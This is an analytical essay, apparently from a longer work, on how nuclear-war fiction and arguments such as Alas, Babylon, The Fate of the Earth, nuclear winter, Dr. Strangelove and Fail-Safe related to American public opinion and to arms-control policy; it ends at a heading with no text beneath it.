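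Wylie's novel is grim. Abbott counts 268 pages of build-up, in which the residents of two neighbouring Midwestern cities argue about whether to prepare, then 20 pages on the heat and blast of a single bomb and 60 on fire, radiation, panic and slow deaths. Another 25 pages show the survivors rebuilding two years later. Brians found the injuries in it almost unparalleled outside the novels about Hiroshima. Wylie wanted to frighten readers into volunteering, and he claimed that a prepared city would save many people whom an unprepared one would lose. Someone who remembered only that the cities recovered would have missed the importance of preparing.

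The claim was more reasonable for smaller bombs. Abbott describes the bomb in *Tomorrow!* as a 100-kiloton fission weapon, while Brians calls it thermonuclear, a type that can be many times more powerful. Wylie seems to have grown less confident as the weapons became more powerful. In *Triumph* (1963), ordinary shelters are death traps, and the people who survive are in an enormous, deeply buried refuge that a rich man has built with its own wells and generators.

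According to Barnes & Noble's *Pat Frank Faced the Threat of Atomic Armageddon and Answered with Hope*, Frank also worked for civil defence in Washington and in 1962 published a guide, *How to Survive the H Bomb and Why*, whose best suggestion was to live in Tasmania. The website SurvivalBlog describes *Alas, Babylon* as a rebuttal of *On the Beach* and a thinly disguised appeal for civil defence, although in the novel Fort Repose owes its survival at least as much to geography as to anything its residents did beforehand.

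### The survivalist novels of the 1980s

Survivalists prepare privately for the collapse of society by storing food, building shelters and often collecting guns. In the early 1980s a new kind of nuclear war novel borrowed some of their outlook. Brians counts more than forty of these violent adventure novels between 1980 and 1984, over half of all the nuclear war fiction published in those years. Earlier decades seldom produced more than one or two a year.

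In Jerry Ahern's series *The Survivalist*, which began in 1981, a combat veteran fights his way across a ruined America. Ahern keeps him away from radiation, which he could not fight with a gun. Two days into the Third World War, another character, a former junior editor, admits that he is "almost having fun". In William Johnstone's *Ashes* novels, which began in 1983, a right-wing utopia eventually replaces the United States. Dean Ing's *Pulling Through* (1983) is closer to a manual. It includes plans for air filters and radiation meters, and its hero would rather help his neighbours than shoot them.

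These books misrepresent nuclear war far more than *Alas, Babylon* does, and they treat political efforts to prevent it as pointless. Actual survivalists had a similar view of prevention, according to Fiske. They tended to think that nuclear war was probable, impossible to prevent and possible to survive, but they did not say they were worried about it. Antinuclear activists believed that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but would not survive one.

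The resemblance does not show that the novels made anyone a survivalist, since people who already owned shelters may simply have enjoyed reading about them. The reviewer Reardon writes in *Book Review* that books like Frank's led some readers to stock up on ammunition and canned goods, but gives no example. Fiske found it unclear how survivalists had formed their views and thought that family, friends and group loyalties were likely influences.

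### Expected survival fell for thirty years

Polls give little sign that survival stories made the American public optimistic. Fiske reports that about 40% of people rated their own chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did so in 1983. This was the only major change she found in people's beliefs about nuclear war over four decades. In the early 1950s, respondents talked about morale, food shortages and broken transport after an attack, but by the 1980s they did not expect to survive one.

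The strong version of the charge, that survival stories determined the nation's beliefs about nuclear war, is wrong because the dates don't fit. *Alas, Babylon* came out in 1959, too late to explain the optimism of the early 1950s, and it stayed in print as that optimism faded. The survivalist boom coincided with the most pessimistic survey answers.

A weaker version could still be true, because a national average can hide an effect on the readers of one genre. Suppose 10% of adults had read *Alas, Babylon* by 1983, and reading it cut the share who rated their chances of survival as poor from 70% to 50%. That would be a very large effect for a novel, but the national figure would fall only from 70% to 68%, a change that an ordinary poll could not distinguish from sampling error. The weapons had also changed greatly since the early 1950s, and pessimism might have risen even faster without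 hopeful novels.

The poll question also does not quite match the charge, because it was about people's own chances, whereas Frank's readers might have changed their minds about the country's chances. A reader in Orlando who expected to die on the first day would answer "poor" even if the novel had convinced them that America would recover.

The link between belief and policy also looks weak. Fiske reports that support for a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons held firm over the decades after 1945, even as people stopped expecting to survive. If hopes of survival had been keeping people from supporting arms control, support should have risen as those hopes faded. But support for a freeze is only a rough guide to how acceptable people find war, and survivalists, who did expect to live, probably opposed the freeze more often than other Americans.

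A study could settle the question by asking people about survival before and after they read one of these novels, and comparing them with people who read something else, but there seems to be no such study. Brians, Abbott and Kelber analyse the books themselves, and the main media studies in Fiske's review concern two films, *The Day After* and *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. Both films show the horrors of nuclear war, and people were less keen to survive one after seeing *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*. Nobody appears to have tested a hopeful story in the same way.

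### Enough shovels

Officials also made hopeful claims, and they had far more authority than novelists. In the early 1980s Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense under Reagan, said that people could survive in a ditch covered with doors, plastic and earth. "If there are enough shovels to go around, everyone is going to make it," he said. Overpeck, who quotes the remark, also describes a Defense Department film that recommended a workbench as protection from blast and fallout. He places both in a tradition, going back to the Eisenhower years, of officials describing nuclear war in familiar household terms so that it sounds less frightening. The scholar Edward Schiappa calls this the "domestication" of nuclear war.

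Jones went much further than Frank by promising that everyone with a shovel would survive. In *Alas, Babylon*, millions die offstage and the heroes owe much of their survival to luck. But about 70% of Americans rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war as poor in 1983, so Jones and his colleagues had not persuaded most of the public.

Official reassurance is a more likely source of the optimism of the early 1950s than survival stories. At that time, 68% of Americans thought that the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. This confidence in the armed forces has little to do with plucky small towns or with shelters, which most novelists who wrote about them treated as traps. It could as easily have come from victory in 1945 as from anything officials said afterwards, and no survey that Fiske cites distinguishes between these explanations.

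Fiske suggests that the confidence disappeared because people came to think that the Soviet Union was ahead in the arms race and that no nuclear war could stay limited. Reagan himself had been telling the country that the Soviets had the greater capacity to fight a nuclear war. If people believed him, his warnings would have undone much of what Jones was trying to achieve.

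## Extinction as an argument: The Fate of the Earth and the freeze campaign

In early 1982 the journalist Jonathan Schell argued in *The New Yorker* that a nuclear war might leave nobody alive, whereas Thomas K. Jones thought that everyone would survive one if there were enough shovels. Schell's three essays came out as a book, *The Fate of the Earth*, the same year. They are the best-known case of extinction framing, which presents a danger as the possible end of the human species and not only as mass death.

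The idea that nuclear war could cause human extinction was older than Schell's *The Fate of the Earth*. A decade after Hiroshima, the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the physicist Albert Einstein warned of "universal death" in a joint manifesto, according to the New York Review of Books. In *The fate of extinction arguments*, Martin (1983), an Australian academic active in the peace movement, noted that many people had believed for decades that a nuclear war could kill everyone, although nobody before Schell had published a detailed scientific case for it. He credited Schell with the first careful case and then tried to refute it.

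Schell argues that a full-scale nuclear war could end the species, and that the loss would then include every future generation as well as the people killed. He concludes that because this loss has no limit, we must treat even an uncertain chance of it as if it were a certainty.

### Could a war kill everyone?

In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, fallout kills the last Australians. Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, based his case for extinction on something other than fallout. He quoted a 1975 National Academy of Sciences report on a war of 10,000 megatons (one megaton equals a million tons of TNT). The report put long-range fallout at about 4 rems per person in the Northern Hemisphere, spread over decades, and a third of that in the Southern. A lethal dose is several hundred rems, so the people in Shute's novel would have survived these doses, except in a few hot spots.

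Schell's main worry was the ozone layer. A nuclear fireball makes nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine, and if it rises high enough it carries the resulting oxides into the stratosphere, where they destroy ozone and let more ultraviolet light reach the ground. The Academy estimated an ozone loss of 30% to 70% in the Northern Hemisphere and 20% to 40% in the Southern. At a 70% loss, ten minutes outdoors would cause incapacitating sunburn. Schell also described damage to the food chain, as the light would blind insects and animals, scald crops and kill plankton. One kind of alga dives to escape bright sunlight, but an ozone loss of only 16% would let through enough light to kill it on the way down.

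Schell also argued that there were probably dangers scientists had not yet found, since they had begun to suspect the ozone danger only around 1970. They could not settle the matter by experiment, because there is only one earth. He concluded that a full-scale war "could lead to the extinction of mankind". He immediately conceded that extinction might be unlikely, since the two sides might not use all their weapons, the ozone loss might be moderate, or nature might withstand the damage.

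Martin's best objection was that only explosions above roughly a megaton lift much nitrogen oxide into the stratosphere, and both superpowers were replacing their largest warheads with more numerous smaller ones. He therefore thought the ultraviolet danger was negligible for the time being. He also pointed out that sunlight passes through about half as much ozone at the equator as at middle latitudes, yet neither people nor animals go blind more often there.

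Martin also thought the direct effects could not kill everyone. Schell had considered a 10,000-megaton attack on the United States alone, but Martin put the whole Soviet arsenal at about 7,500 megatons and the American one at 3,500. He estimated that killing most people on earth would take 10,000 megatons or more for the United States, as much again for Europe, as much again for China, and so on. In his worst case, about 500 million people would be killed directly, and perhaps several hundred million more would die if farming and trade collapsed. Some 4 billion would survive, most of them uninjured.

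Schell had already given a partial answer by pointing out that such estimates keep changing. The atmospheric scientist Michael McElroy had told him that estimates of the harm to ozone fell after 1975 and rose again from about 1977. Martin accepted that unknown effects were possible and gave an example. In mid-1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks showed that smoke from burning cities and forests could block much of the sunlight for months. Schell's book had put the cooling from dust and smoke at about one degree Fahrenheit.

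A serious surprise arrived within months of the book's publication. But surprises can also be good news, as the switch to smaller warheads was for the ozone layer. Not knowing how much damage the earth can withstand is a reason to say that extinction is possible, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how likely extinction is.

### The people who would never be born

Schell distinguished the death of the species from the deaths of its members by asking readers to imagine that births stopped while everyone alive remained unharmed. "Not one life would have been shortened by a single day," he wrote, yet humanity would eventually be gone. A nuclear war would cause both losses at once, and he feared that people stunned by billions of deaths would never notice the loss of the species. The philosopher Derek Parfit similarly argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that the difference between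 a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone is much greater than the difference between peace and the 99% war.

The obvious objection is that people who are never conceived lose nothing, so a war that kills everyone is worse than a war with a few survivors only by the number of extra deaths. Schell replied that human extinction might be a limited setback in the history of life when seen from outside, but nobody lives outside human life, and from within it the end of the species is a loss of a different order. This reply requires only that living people care about what will outlast them, as most people seem to, not that the unborn be victims.

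Martin doubted that the point made much practical difference, because 500 million deaths were already reason enough for the most strenuous efforts against war. That is true of the decision whether to act, but the point matters more when governments have to compare dangers. Martin suspected that biological warfare and genetic engineering threatened extinction more than nuclear war did, though he admitted he had studied them less.

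### Treating a chance as a certainty

In the last and boldest step of his argument in *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell compared the stake to infinity. A fraction of infinity is still infinite, he reasoned, so we have "no right to gamble". The possibility of extinction and its certainty are very different scientifically, but Schell held that "morally they are the same".

Part of this is ordinary reasoning about risk. An expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Suppose a nuclear war has a 98% chance of killing 500 million people and a 2% chance of ending the species. Suppose also that extinction counts as the loss of 100 billion lives, made up of the 4.5 billion people then living and a modest allowance for the unborn. The expected loss from a war is then 0.98 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 100, or 2.49 billion lives. Extinction accounts for 2 billion of that, about four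 times as much as the far more likely outcome. Someone who accepts that future generations count can therefore think extinction very unlikely and still worry about it most.

Schell's rule replaces the 2% with 100%, which raises the loss from a war to 100 billion. This change can reverse a decision. Suppose a government is deciding whether to cut large arsenals drastically. Supporters of deterrence persuade it that the cuts would make war somewhat more likely, and scientists tell it that a war fought with the smaller arsenals would almost certainly leave survivors.

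| | Large arsenals | Small arsenals |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 4% | 6% |
| Chance that a war ends the species | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected loss if war comes | 2.49 billion | 0.6 billion |
| Expected loss, allowing for the chance of war | 100 million | 36 million |
| The same, if any chance of extinction counts as certain | 4 billion | 6 billion |

The cuts are clearly better by expected loss. But Schell's rule favors the large arsenals, a result he would have hated, because it leaves out the improvement from 2% to 0.1% and counts only the higher chance of war. Treating the stake as literally infinite doesn't help, since both options then have an infinite expected loss and the government cannot choose between them.

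A defender of Schell could answer that these percentages are invented, and that nobody can measure the real ones without risking the event itself. A government that relies on such numbers may be badly wrong and will get no chance to correct the mistake. Schell also wanted to end the gamble altogether, not to rank arsenals, and the book's last essay presents a choice between survival and national sovereignty. These are good reasons for great caution, but they do not justify the rule. Governments could rebuild weapons they had abolished, so every policy leaves some risk, and people still have to decide which risk is smaller.

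The rule also makes it easy to slide from "might" to "would". Martin complained that Schell carefully introduced his worst cases as possibilities but tended to drop the qualifications later in the book. A reader could conclude that scientists expected a nuclear war to kill everyone, which Schell had called a misrepresentation.

### The campaign's course

People usually remember *The Fate of the Earth* as an inspiration for freeze activists, according to DIIS's *Today's debates on climate and species extinction can take inspiration*. The campaign was nearly two years old when the book's essays appeared. According to the historian Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote its founding document, a four-page call for a mutual freeze, in April 1980. Others had suggested a freeze before her, including President Lyndon Johnson. In western Massachusetts,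 the activist Randall Kehler and his helpers collected over 12,000 signatures to put the idea on the ballot that November. The measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Ronald Reagan won the same day.

By August 1981, eighty-four groups were working for a similar vote in California. In March 1982 a *Newsweek* poll found 60% of Americans in favour of a freeze, though 43% had not heard of the campaign. On 12 June nearly a million people gathered in New York's Central Park, the largest protest in the country's history up to then. That autumn nine states voted on a freeze, and all but Arizona approved it.

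Fiske's review reports 77% support for a mutual freeze, with little difference between men and women, young and old, or rich and poor. Few of those in favour acted on their view. The California vote was also much closer than such polls would suggest, at 52% to 48%, although supporters spent about $2 million on advertising. Opponents, including the actor Charlton Heston, appealed to the widespread doubt that the Soviet Union would honour a freeze.

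The freeze campaign had even more difficulty in Congress. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution, 204 to 202. In May 1983 it passed one, 278 to 149, but the text was non-binding and left the timing to the two governments. A week later Congress authorised money for the MX missile. That autumn the Senate voted the freeze down, 58 to 40.

Maar blames the decline partly on politicians who used the campaign's popularity without sharing its commitment. In March 1983 Reagan also proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a shield against incoming missiles, which let him promise safety from nuclear weapons without a freeze. The Soviet attack on a Korean airliner that September made it harder to win support for an agreement with Moscow. In 1984 the campaign's political arm failed to unseat Reagan, and the movement later merged with SANE, another peace group. A later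 section considers whether the campaign influenced Reagan's arms policy.

### What the book added

The strongest evidence that the book mattered comes from the campaign's opponents. On 16 April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, warned the deputy chief of staff, Michael Deaver, about demonstrations that summer. By Maar's account, Cavaney expected the success of works such as *The Fate of the Earth*, together with a week of local antinuclear events, to push the freeze "into the forefront of conventional folklore". He added that the "potential destruction of mankind" gave the issue a moral weight that would bring in clergy and churchgoers. His warning linked both the book and extinction framing to the campaign's growth, but it was a worried official's prediction and doesn't establish why people joined.

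Two weeks before *The Fate of the Earth* was published, a review in Time called it "powerful but flawed" and was already describing it as a "highbrow blockbuster". But it was one of more than 100 books about nuclear fear published between 1980 and 1982, and Maar attributes the freeze campaign's sudden growth mainly to Reagan's arms build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a nuclear war. The Central Park rally was also organized around a separate event, a United Nations special session on disarmament.

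The freeze also fits the book's argument poorly. If existing arsenals could end the species, a freeze would leave that danger in place. During ABC's discussion after *The Day After*, an audience member asked whether everything in the film would still be possible under a freeze. Carl Sagan, a panelist, could only call a freeze an excellent first step. The book probably brought the campaign readers and urgency in the spring of 1982, but the campaign was already growing fast and did not get its idea or organisation from the book.

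### Nuclear winter

Sagan also had a new argument that nuclear war could cause extinction. In 1971, measurements from a spacecraft orbiting Mars showed that a planet-wide dust storm had warmed the upper air and cooled the ground, and he wondered whether dust could do the same on Earth. He and four colleagues, known by their initials as TTAPS, later applied the idea to nuclear war and added the smoke that Crutzen and Birks had described. In their baseline case, a war of 5,000 megatons cut sunlight to a few per cent of normal and lowered land temperatures to −25°C, killing crops and farm animals. Smaller warheads would not prevent this, because they would also set cities on fire.

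Sagan took the finding to the public before the paper appeared in *Science*, which was due to print it in December. Other scientists had reviewed the work privately in April. According to Powell, Sagan hired a public relations firm and organised a conference in Washington with a satellite link to Soviet scientists. On 30 October 1983, the day before the conference opened, he published an article in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement with about 80 million readers. He told them that neither a shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "Something you can do" suggested writing to Reagan and Andropov, and the magazine offered to deliver the letters.

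The message reached some people quickly. A teacher in Denver reported that students who had read about nuclear winter thought *The Day After* made the bombs look too easy to survive.

Sagan claimed more agreement than he had. In *Foreign Affairs* he wrote that "there appears to be no significant disagreement in the conclusions". In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider disagreed in the same journal. They calculated that a nuclear war would cause something closer to a "nuclear fall", with effects that varied widely by place and season. Harvests might fail on a huge scale, but the war would probably not kill everyone.

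The correction seems to have come too late to change what the public believed. The historian Paul Edwards, whom Powell quotes, judged that nuclear winter had by then "gained a permanent place in the popular political imagination". Among people who followed the science, the revision gave sceptics an easy argument, which Sagan's claim of consensus strengthened. How much this reduced trust is unclear, since nobody seems to have surveyed it.

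Later studies challenged the revision. In 2007 Alan Robock and colleagues ran a modern climate model and found severe cooling that lasted for years. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people. These results are much closer to Sagan's view than to Martin's, though they still imply that some people would survive.

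### Fear peaked early

Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions, asked between 1980 and 1991, about whether a nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The share saying yes peaked at about 40% in 1982. It was about 39% in 1983, when the theory of nuclear winter and *The Day After* reached the public, and 22.5% in 1991. The questions varied, so the small drop after 1982 is weak evidence of a change in opinion, but neither the theory nor the film seems to have made people think a war was more likely.

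Schell's essays appeared in the peak year, so the averages cannot rule out that the essays raised expectations. But Reagan's policies are a more likely cause. In the March 1982 *Newsweek* poll, a third of respondents thought his administration was increasing the chance of nuclear war.

Extinction framing is about how bad a nuclear war would be, so whether people would want to survive one is a better test of its effect than how likely they think war is. In March 1982, 53% of Americans said they would not want to survive an all-out nuclear war, and by November 1985 the figure was 63%. The rise would fit people having learned to picture a darker aftermath, but it rests on only two polls, and most people already said they would not want to survive before the term "nuclear winter" existed. Pollsters seldom asked whether humanity would survive, which was the belief that Schell and Sagan were trying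 to change.

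## Satire and tragedy: Dr. Strangelove and Fail-Safe

Two 1964 films, Stanley Kubrick's *Dr. Strangelove* and Sidney Lumet's *Fail-Safe*, dealt with how a nuclear war could begin when neither government wanted one. *Dr. Strangelove* opened in January and *Fail-Safe* in October, and they tell nearly the same story. American bombers head for the Soviet Union without the president's approval, he telephones the Soviet leader to warn him, and the two sides try together to stop the planes but fail. Kubrick made the story a comedy, while Lumet made it a serious drama.

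In the early 1960s the American government also adopted two safeguards against accidental or unauthorised war, coded locks on some nuclear weapons and a direct line to Moscow. It adopted both before the films came out, so the films could not have prompted them. There is a stronger case that an older novel had an influence.

### How each war starts

In *Dr. Strangelove*, General Jack D. Ripper starts the war because he believes that Communists are using fluoridated water to pollute Americans' "precious bodily fluids". He orders his bombers to attack under Plan R, which lets a lower commander order retaliation if an enemy strike has cut off the president. The crews' radios then reject any message without a secret prefix, and Ripper kills himself before anyone can make him reveal it. A British officer works out the prefix from Ripper's doodles, and headquarters recalls every surviving bomber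 except one with a damaged radio. That plane's bomb triggers the Soviet "Doomsday Machine", a set of cobalt bombs that go off automatically and make the earth uninhabitable for a century.

In *Fail-Safe*, the 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler, a machine failure causes an accidental American nuclear attack on Moscow. According to EBSCO's summary, radar picks up an unidentified aircraft and American bombers fly to their holding points, but the intruder turns out to be an airliner with engine trouble. Five squadrons turn back. Group Six flies on because a small capacitor has blown in a control machine and nobody noticed. The crews have orders to ignore voices on the radio, which an enemy could imitate, so they ignore the president too. He cannot save Moscow, and he has an American general bomb New York to convince the Soviet leader that the attack was an accident.

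Kubrick blames people, and above all their reasoning. The Doomsday Machine follows logically from deterrence. A threat to retaliate works only if the enemy believes it, and a human leader might hesitate, so the Soviet planners have made retaliation automatic. But nobody can stop the machine after a mistake, and it has deterred no one because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

Lumet blames equipment too fast and complicated for anyone to supervise, along with each side's suspicion of the other. His president and generals are mostly intelligent and honest. A viewer could leave *Fail-Safe* wanting better controls, a reliable link between the two capitals and more trust. In *Dr. Strangelove*, though, the telephone and the recall code both work and the world still ends, so the only remedy left is to give up the strategy the characters are following.

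A satirist wants viewers to judge the characters, finding their conduct ridiculous and then recognising it in real people. A tragedian wants viewers to grieve with capable people who have only terrible choices left. Viewers can pity Henry Fonda's president in *Fail-Safe* as he gives up New York without thinking that anyone was a fool.

The contrast is not perfect, since *Fail-Safe* also mocks strategists. Its Dr. Groeteschele is a caricature of Herman Kahn, who wrote about fighting and limiting nuclear war. Brians finds the novel's chain of mishaps fairly convincing and its New York bargain the least persuasive part, a parody of the limited wars Kahn described. Kubrick thought Groeteschele so close to his own Dr. Strangelove that he cited the resemblance in a plagiarism dispute, according to *Red Alert (novel)*, an encyclopedia entry on the book behind his film.

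### The rebuttals

Both films carry a notice that the military says events like those they depict cannot happen. *Fail Safe (1964)* (2025) reproduces the notice at the end of Lumet's film, which credits "a rigidly enforced system of safeguards and controls". The essay adds that Americans at the time were not inclined to believe this assurance.

Time magazine was among the critics who accused Burdick and Wheeler of reversing the principle they had named their novel after. It explained that a bomber reaching its holding point, the "fail-safe point", had to turn round unless its pilot received a positive order to go on. If communications broke down, the planes would come home.

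The objection is strong but incomplete. Silence would have sent the bombers back, but the accident in the novel produces a false attack order. The safeguard against that was authentication, the checking of coded messages at several levels, which Time said the Air Force had.

The philosopher Sidney Hook wrote the fullest reply, a pamphlet called *The Fail-Safe Fallacy*. In a letter defending the pamphlet, Hook (1964) said that the novel claimed to be sober truth, not fantasy, and that he had set out to expose its claim that accidental war was inescapable. He also said the novel had made a "terrific impact on its readers", though no survey of those readers seems to exist.

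Whether accidental war is inescapable depends on whether the yearly danger stays constant. If the chance were 1% every year, the chance of at least one accidental war would be almost 40% over fifty years and more than 99% over five hundred. But if better safeguards halved the yearly chance every decade, the total would never pass about 18%, however long the weapons existed. Hook was right that a possible accident is not a certain one, but he still needed evidence that the yearly chance was low or falling, and the relevant facts were secret.

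The argument became personal. One reader wrote to The New York Review of Books (1964) that Hook wanted to stop a best-seller from spreading a pernicious idea. In his review of *Dr. Strangelove*, the critic Robert Brustein had mocked Hook for writing eighty-odd pages against a cheap fantasy. In a reply printed beneath a letter from Josephson, Pickard and colleagues, Brustein admitted that the pamphlet had only twenty-seven pages but said that "it seemed much longer".

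The Air Force made a documentary called *SAC Command Post*, which Burr (2010) published in *The Air Force versus Hollywood*. It is about the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. It shows the underground headquarters and explains "positive control", the rule that bombers return unless they receive a go message, and how crews had to act together to authenticate an attack order. A newspaper visible in one shot seems to date from June 1963, two months after *The New York Times* had described Kubrick's plot. Burr infers from the timing that the Air Force wanted to rebut such stories, but he found very little on how the documentary came to be made.

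He also found no evidence that the Air Force ever showed the film to anyone. He suggests that officials may have thought it was a bad time for a film about readiness for nuclear war, since President Johnson wanted calmer relations with Moscow. Governments rebutted other nuclear stories more openly, but this rebuttal cannot have affected the public.

### Locks and the hotline came first

A coded lock, or permissive action link, keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for American weapons assigned to NATO. The main worry was weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, where visiting members of Congress had found American custody alarmingly weak. The hotline was a direct telegraph link between Washington and Moscow.

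| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1958 | Peter George publishes *Red Alert*; an early hotline proposal fails |
| March 1960 | The editor of *Parade* magazine calls for a hotline |
| September 1960 | Thomas Schelling publishes his article on accidental war |
| April 1962 | American negotiators propose a hotline in Geneva |
| June 1962 | Kennedy orders coded locks |
| October 1962 | The novel *Fail-Safe* appears; the Cuban missile crisis |
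| June 1963 | The two governments sign the hotline agreement |
| August 1963 | The hotline starts working |
| January 1964 | *Dr. Strangelove* opens |
| October 1964 | *Fail-Safe* opens |

Neither film can have caused the locks or the hotline, since even the novel *Fail-Safe* came out after Kennedy had ordered the locks and the United States had proposed the hotline. The novel could in principle have helped the hotline in the last eight months before it was agreed, but the missile crisis happened in the month the novel came out and is a far better explanation. In *Nuclear Hotlines*, Miller (2020) describes Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, trying to settle the crisis through ordinary diplomatic channels, with messages sometimes arriving hours late. The Soviet government accepted the hotline idea in April 1963.

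A presidential task force recommended a U.S.-Soviet hotline in 1961, the year before the Cuban Missile Crisis, but the military and the State Department refused, according to Gale's *U.S.-Soviet Communication Link Turns 60*. Thacher (1990) reports in *Crisis Communications Between Superpowers* that some State Department officials feared the president would talk to Moscow without their knowledge, while the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff warned of Russian tricks.

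The films helped shape how people picture the hotline. In both, the president speaks to the Soviet leader by phone, and Smithsonian Magazine's *There Never Was Such a Thing as a Red Phone* traces the myth of a red telephone partly to those scenes. The real hotline was never a telephone. Officials chose teletype, partly because spoken words in two languages are easy to misunderstand.

Nanz (2010), in *Communication in Crisis*, describes a 1984 commercial for the presidential candidate Walter Mondale in which a voice talks about the hand that picks up the hotline phone. Even Robert McNamara, who as Secretary of Defense took the first Soviet call for the president in 1967, wrote about it in his memoirs as though someone were waiting to speak. Nanz points out that the telephone adds to the story a cool-headed leader who can talk his way out of a war. The two films helped spread the false belief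 that the hotline was a telephone, but so did many other works, and no survey shows how many people got it from the films.

### Red Alert and Thomas Schelling

Peter George, a former Royal Air Force officer, published *Red Alert* in the United States as Peter Bryant. Its general thinks war with Russia is inevitable and tries to force his country to strike first, while it can still win. He is not a comic lunatic like the general in Kubrick's film. As in the film, an officer finds the recall code among the dead general's doodles, but in the novel the Soviet Union and the United States both survive.

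The novel's readers included Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist and leading theorist of nuclear strategy. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling (1960) complained that accidental war "should not be left to novelists", but wrote that *Red Alert* "exceeds in thoughtfulness any nonfiction available on how war might start". He supposed that George had invented the crucial details and did not claim that the Air Force worked that way. He admired how hard George had made the general's task, and he thought the last-minute bargaining between the two governments deserved the most attention.

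Schelling himself argued that accidents do not cause war, because somebody still has to decide to start one. A false alarm is dangerous mainly when each side thinks it must strike first or lose its weapons. A government whose forces can survive an attack has time to check whether an alarm is real, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to panic. More accidents therefore need not mean more danger of war. He wrote that keeping some bombers always in the air might lead to more crashes but would put commanders under less pressure to react at once.

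Later events fit the distinction. B-52s carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968, and neither crash brought the superpowers close to war. These crashes are an easy test of it, though, because a crashed bomber does not look much like an attack.

The same article describes an early version of the hotline. Schelling wanted governments to be able to tell each other quickly that an accident had happened, ask the other side to wait, and agree on who would stand down first. In 1961, while working for the Defense Department, he suggested a direct link to a planner at the State Department, whose chief became a strong advocate. He later credited *Red Alert* with making governments more aware of the need for one. In The Harvard Crimson he also credited his research centre at Harvard, which had prodded two officials to persuade the American negotiator in Geneva to propose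 it.

*Red Alert* does better than either film on the attribution test. An adviser inside the government had read it, and a contemporary document discusses both the novel and the remedy, which fits the novel's climax. But that document is Schelling's article, not a government record, and the case for the book is much weaker because the idea was already public. Six months before the article, Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade*, had proposed a hotline in an open letter to the two leaders, and thousands of his readers wrote in support. This Day in Quotes describes the link that the two governments agreed on in 1963 as the system Gorkin had suggested. IEEE-USA InSight notes that several people suggested a hotline after *Red Alert* came out, but the order of events alone does not show that they got the idea from it. The novel probably sharpened one important adviser's thinking about a measure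 that others were already proposing and that the Cuban crisis finally brought about.

The evidence is thinner for the locks. *Almost Everything in Dr. Strangelove Was True* (2014) quotes the journalist Eric Schlosser, who found that a senior Defense Department official had sent *Red Alert* to every member of a Pentagon scientific committee on ballistic missiles, where people took it seriously as a warning. The book therefore had readers near the decision, but no known record links it to Kennedy's order. The order also matches the book poorly, because it was about weapons in NATO's hands and George's story is about American bombers flying from their own bases.

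There is much clearer evidence that Schelling influenced Kubrick than that Kubrick influenced policy. According to Marginal Revolution's *Schelling and Kubrick* (2005), Kubrick discovered the novel when a London newspaper reprinted Schelling's discussion of it. He and George then spent an afternoon and evening with Schelling and two other strategists, trying to update the plot for an age of long-range missiles. "We had a hell of a time getting that damn war started," Schelling recalled. They decided that starting it required somebody crazy in the Air Force, and by his account the film then became a comedy.

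### How far the films were right

Experts scorned *Dr. Strangelove* in 1964. Common Dreams cites one at the Institute for Strategic Studies who called its events "impossible on a dozen counts". A former Deputy Secretary of Defense flatly denied that anyone could authorise the use of a nuclear weapon without the president.

That denial was wrong. Drawing on records the government has since released, Schlosser wrote in *The New Yorker* in 2014 that President Eisenhower had reluctantly allowed officers to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him in time. Practical Eschatology's *The New Yorker* (2014) quotes his passage saying that Air Force pilots could fire nuclear rockets at Soviet bombers heading for the United States, and that about half a dozen senior commanders could use far more powerful weapons if their forces were under attack. Burr calls this advance delegation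 one of the most sensitive secrets of the Cold War, and *SAC Command Post* leaves it out.

Plan R is still an exaggeration, since Eisenhower gave the larger authority to a handful of top commanders, not to the head of a single base. But bombers had no coded locks at the time, and Burr notes that their crews could to some extent have used their weapons without permission. The Candler Blog's *The Truths Behind 'Dr. Strangelove'* (2014) quotes Schlosser's conclusion that American officers could have started a world war by themselves. Schlosser also reported that when the Air Force later put codes on its Minuteman missiles, it used the same one at every site, which the Air Force denies.

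The president's failure to recall the planes was also closer to the truth than audiences could have known. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, said that there was no order for stopping an attack once crews had received the go code. The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) reports that officers gave him the reason: the Soviets might discover a stop code and use it to turn the whole force back. Kubrick's president hears the same explanation. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who became an expert on command systems, disagreed and told the magazine about sealed codes for ending a mission.

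The Dish's *Not-So-Strangelove* (2014) quotes Schlosser as saying that the comedy described these dangers far more accurately than the White House, the Pentagon or the mainstream press did. He considered the Doomsday Machine the film's most absurd invention, but in the 1970s the Soviet Union began work on Perimeter, a system that could pass on launch orders if Soviet leaders were dead and that, like the film's machine, was kept secret.

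The released records support *Fail-Safe* less than they support *Dr. Strangelove*. They describe what people could do without permission, which is Kubrick's subject, but do not show that a blown capacitor could send an attack order. They also do not establish how likely an unauthorised attack was, though according to Schlosser, McNamara privately worried about one.

### Does satire last longer?

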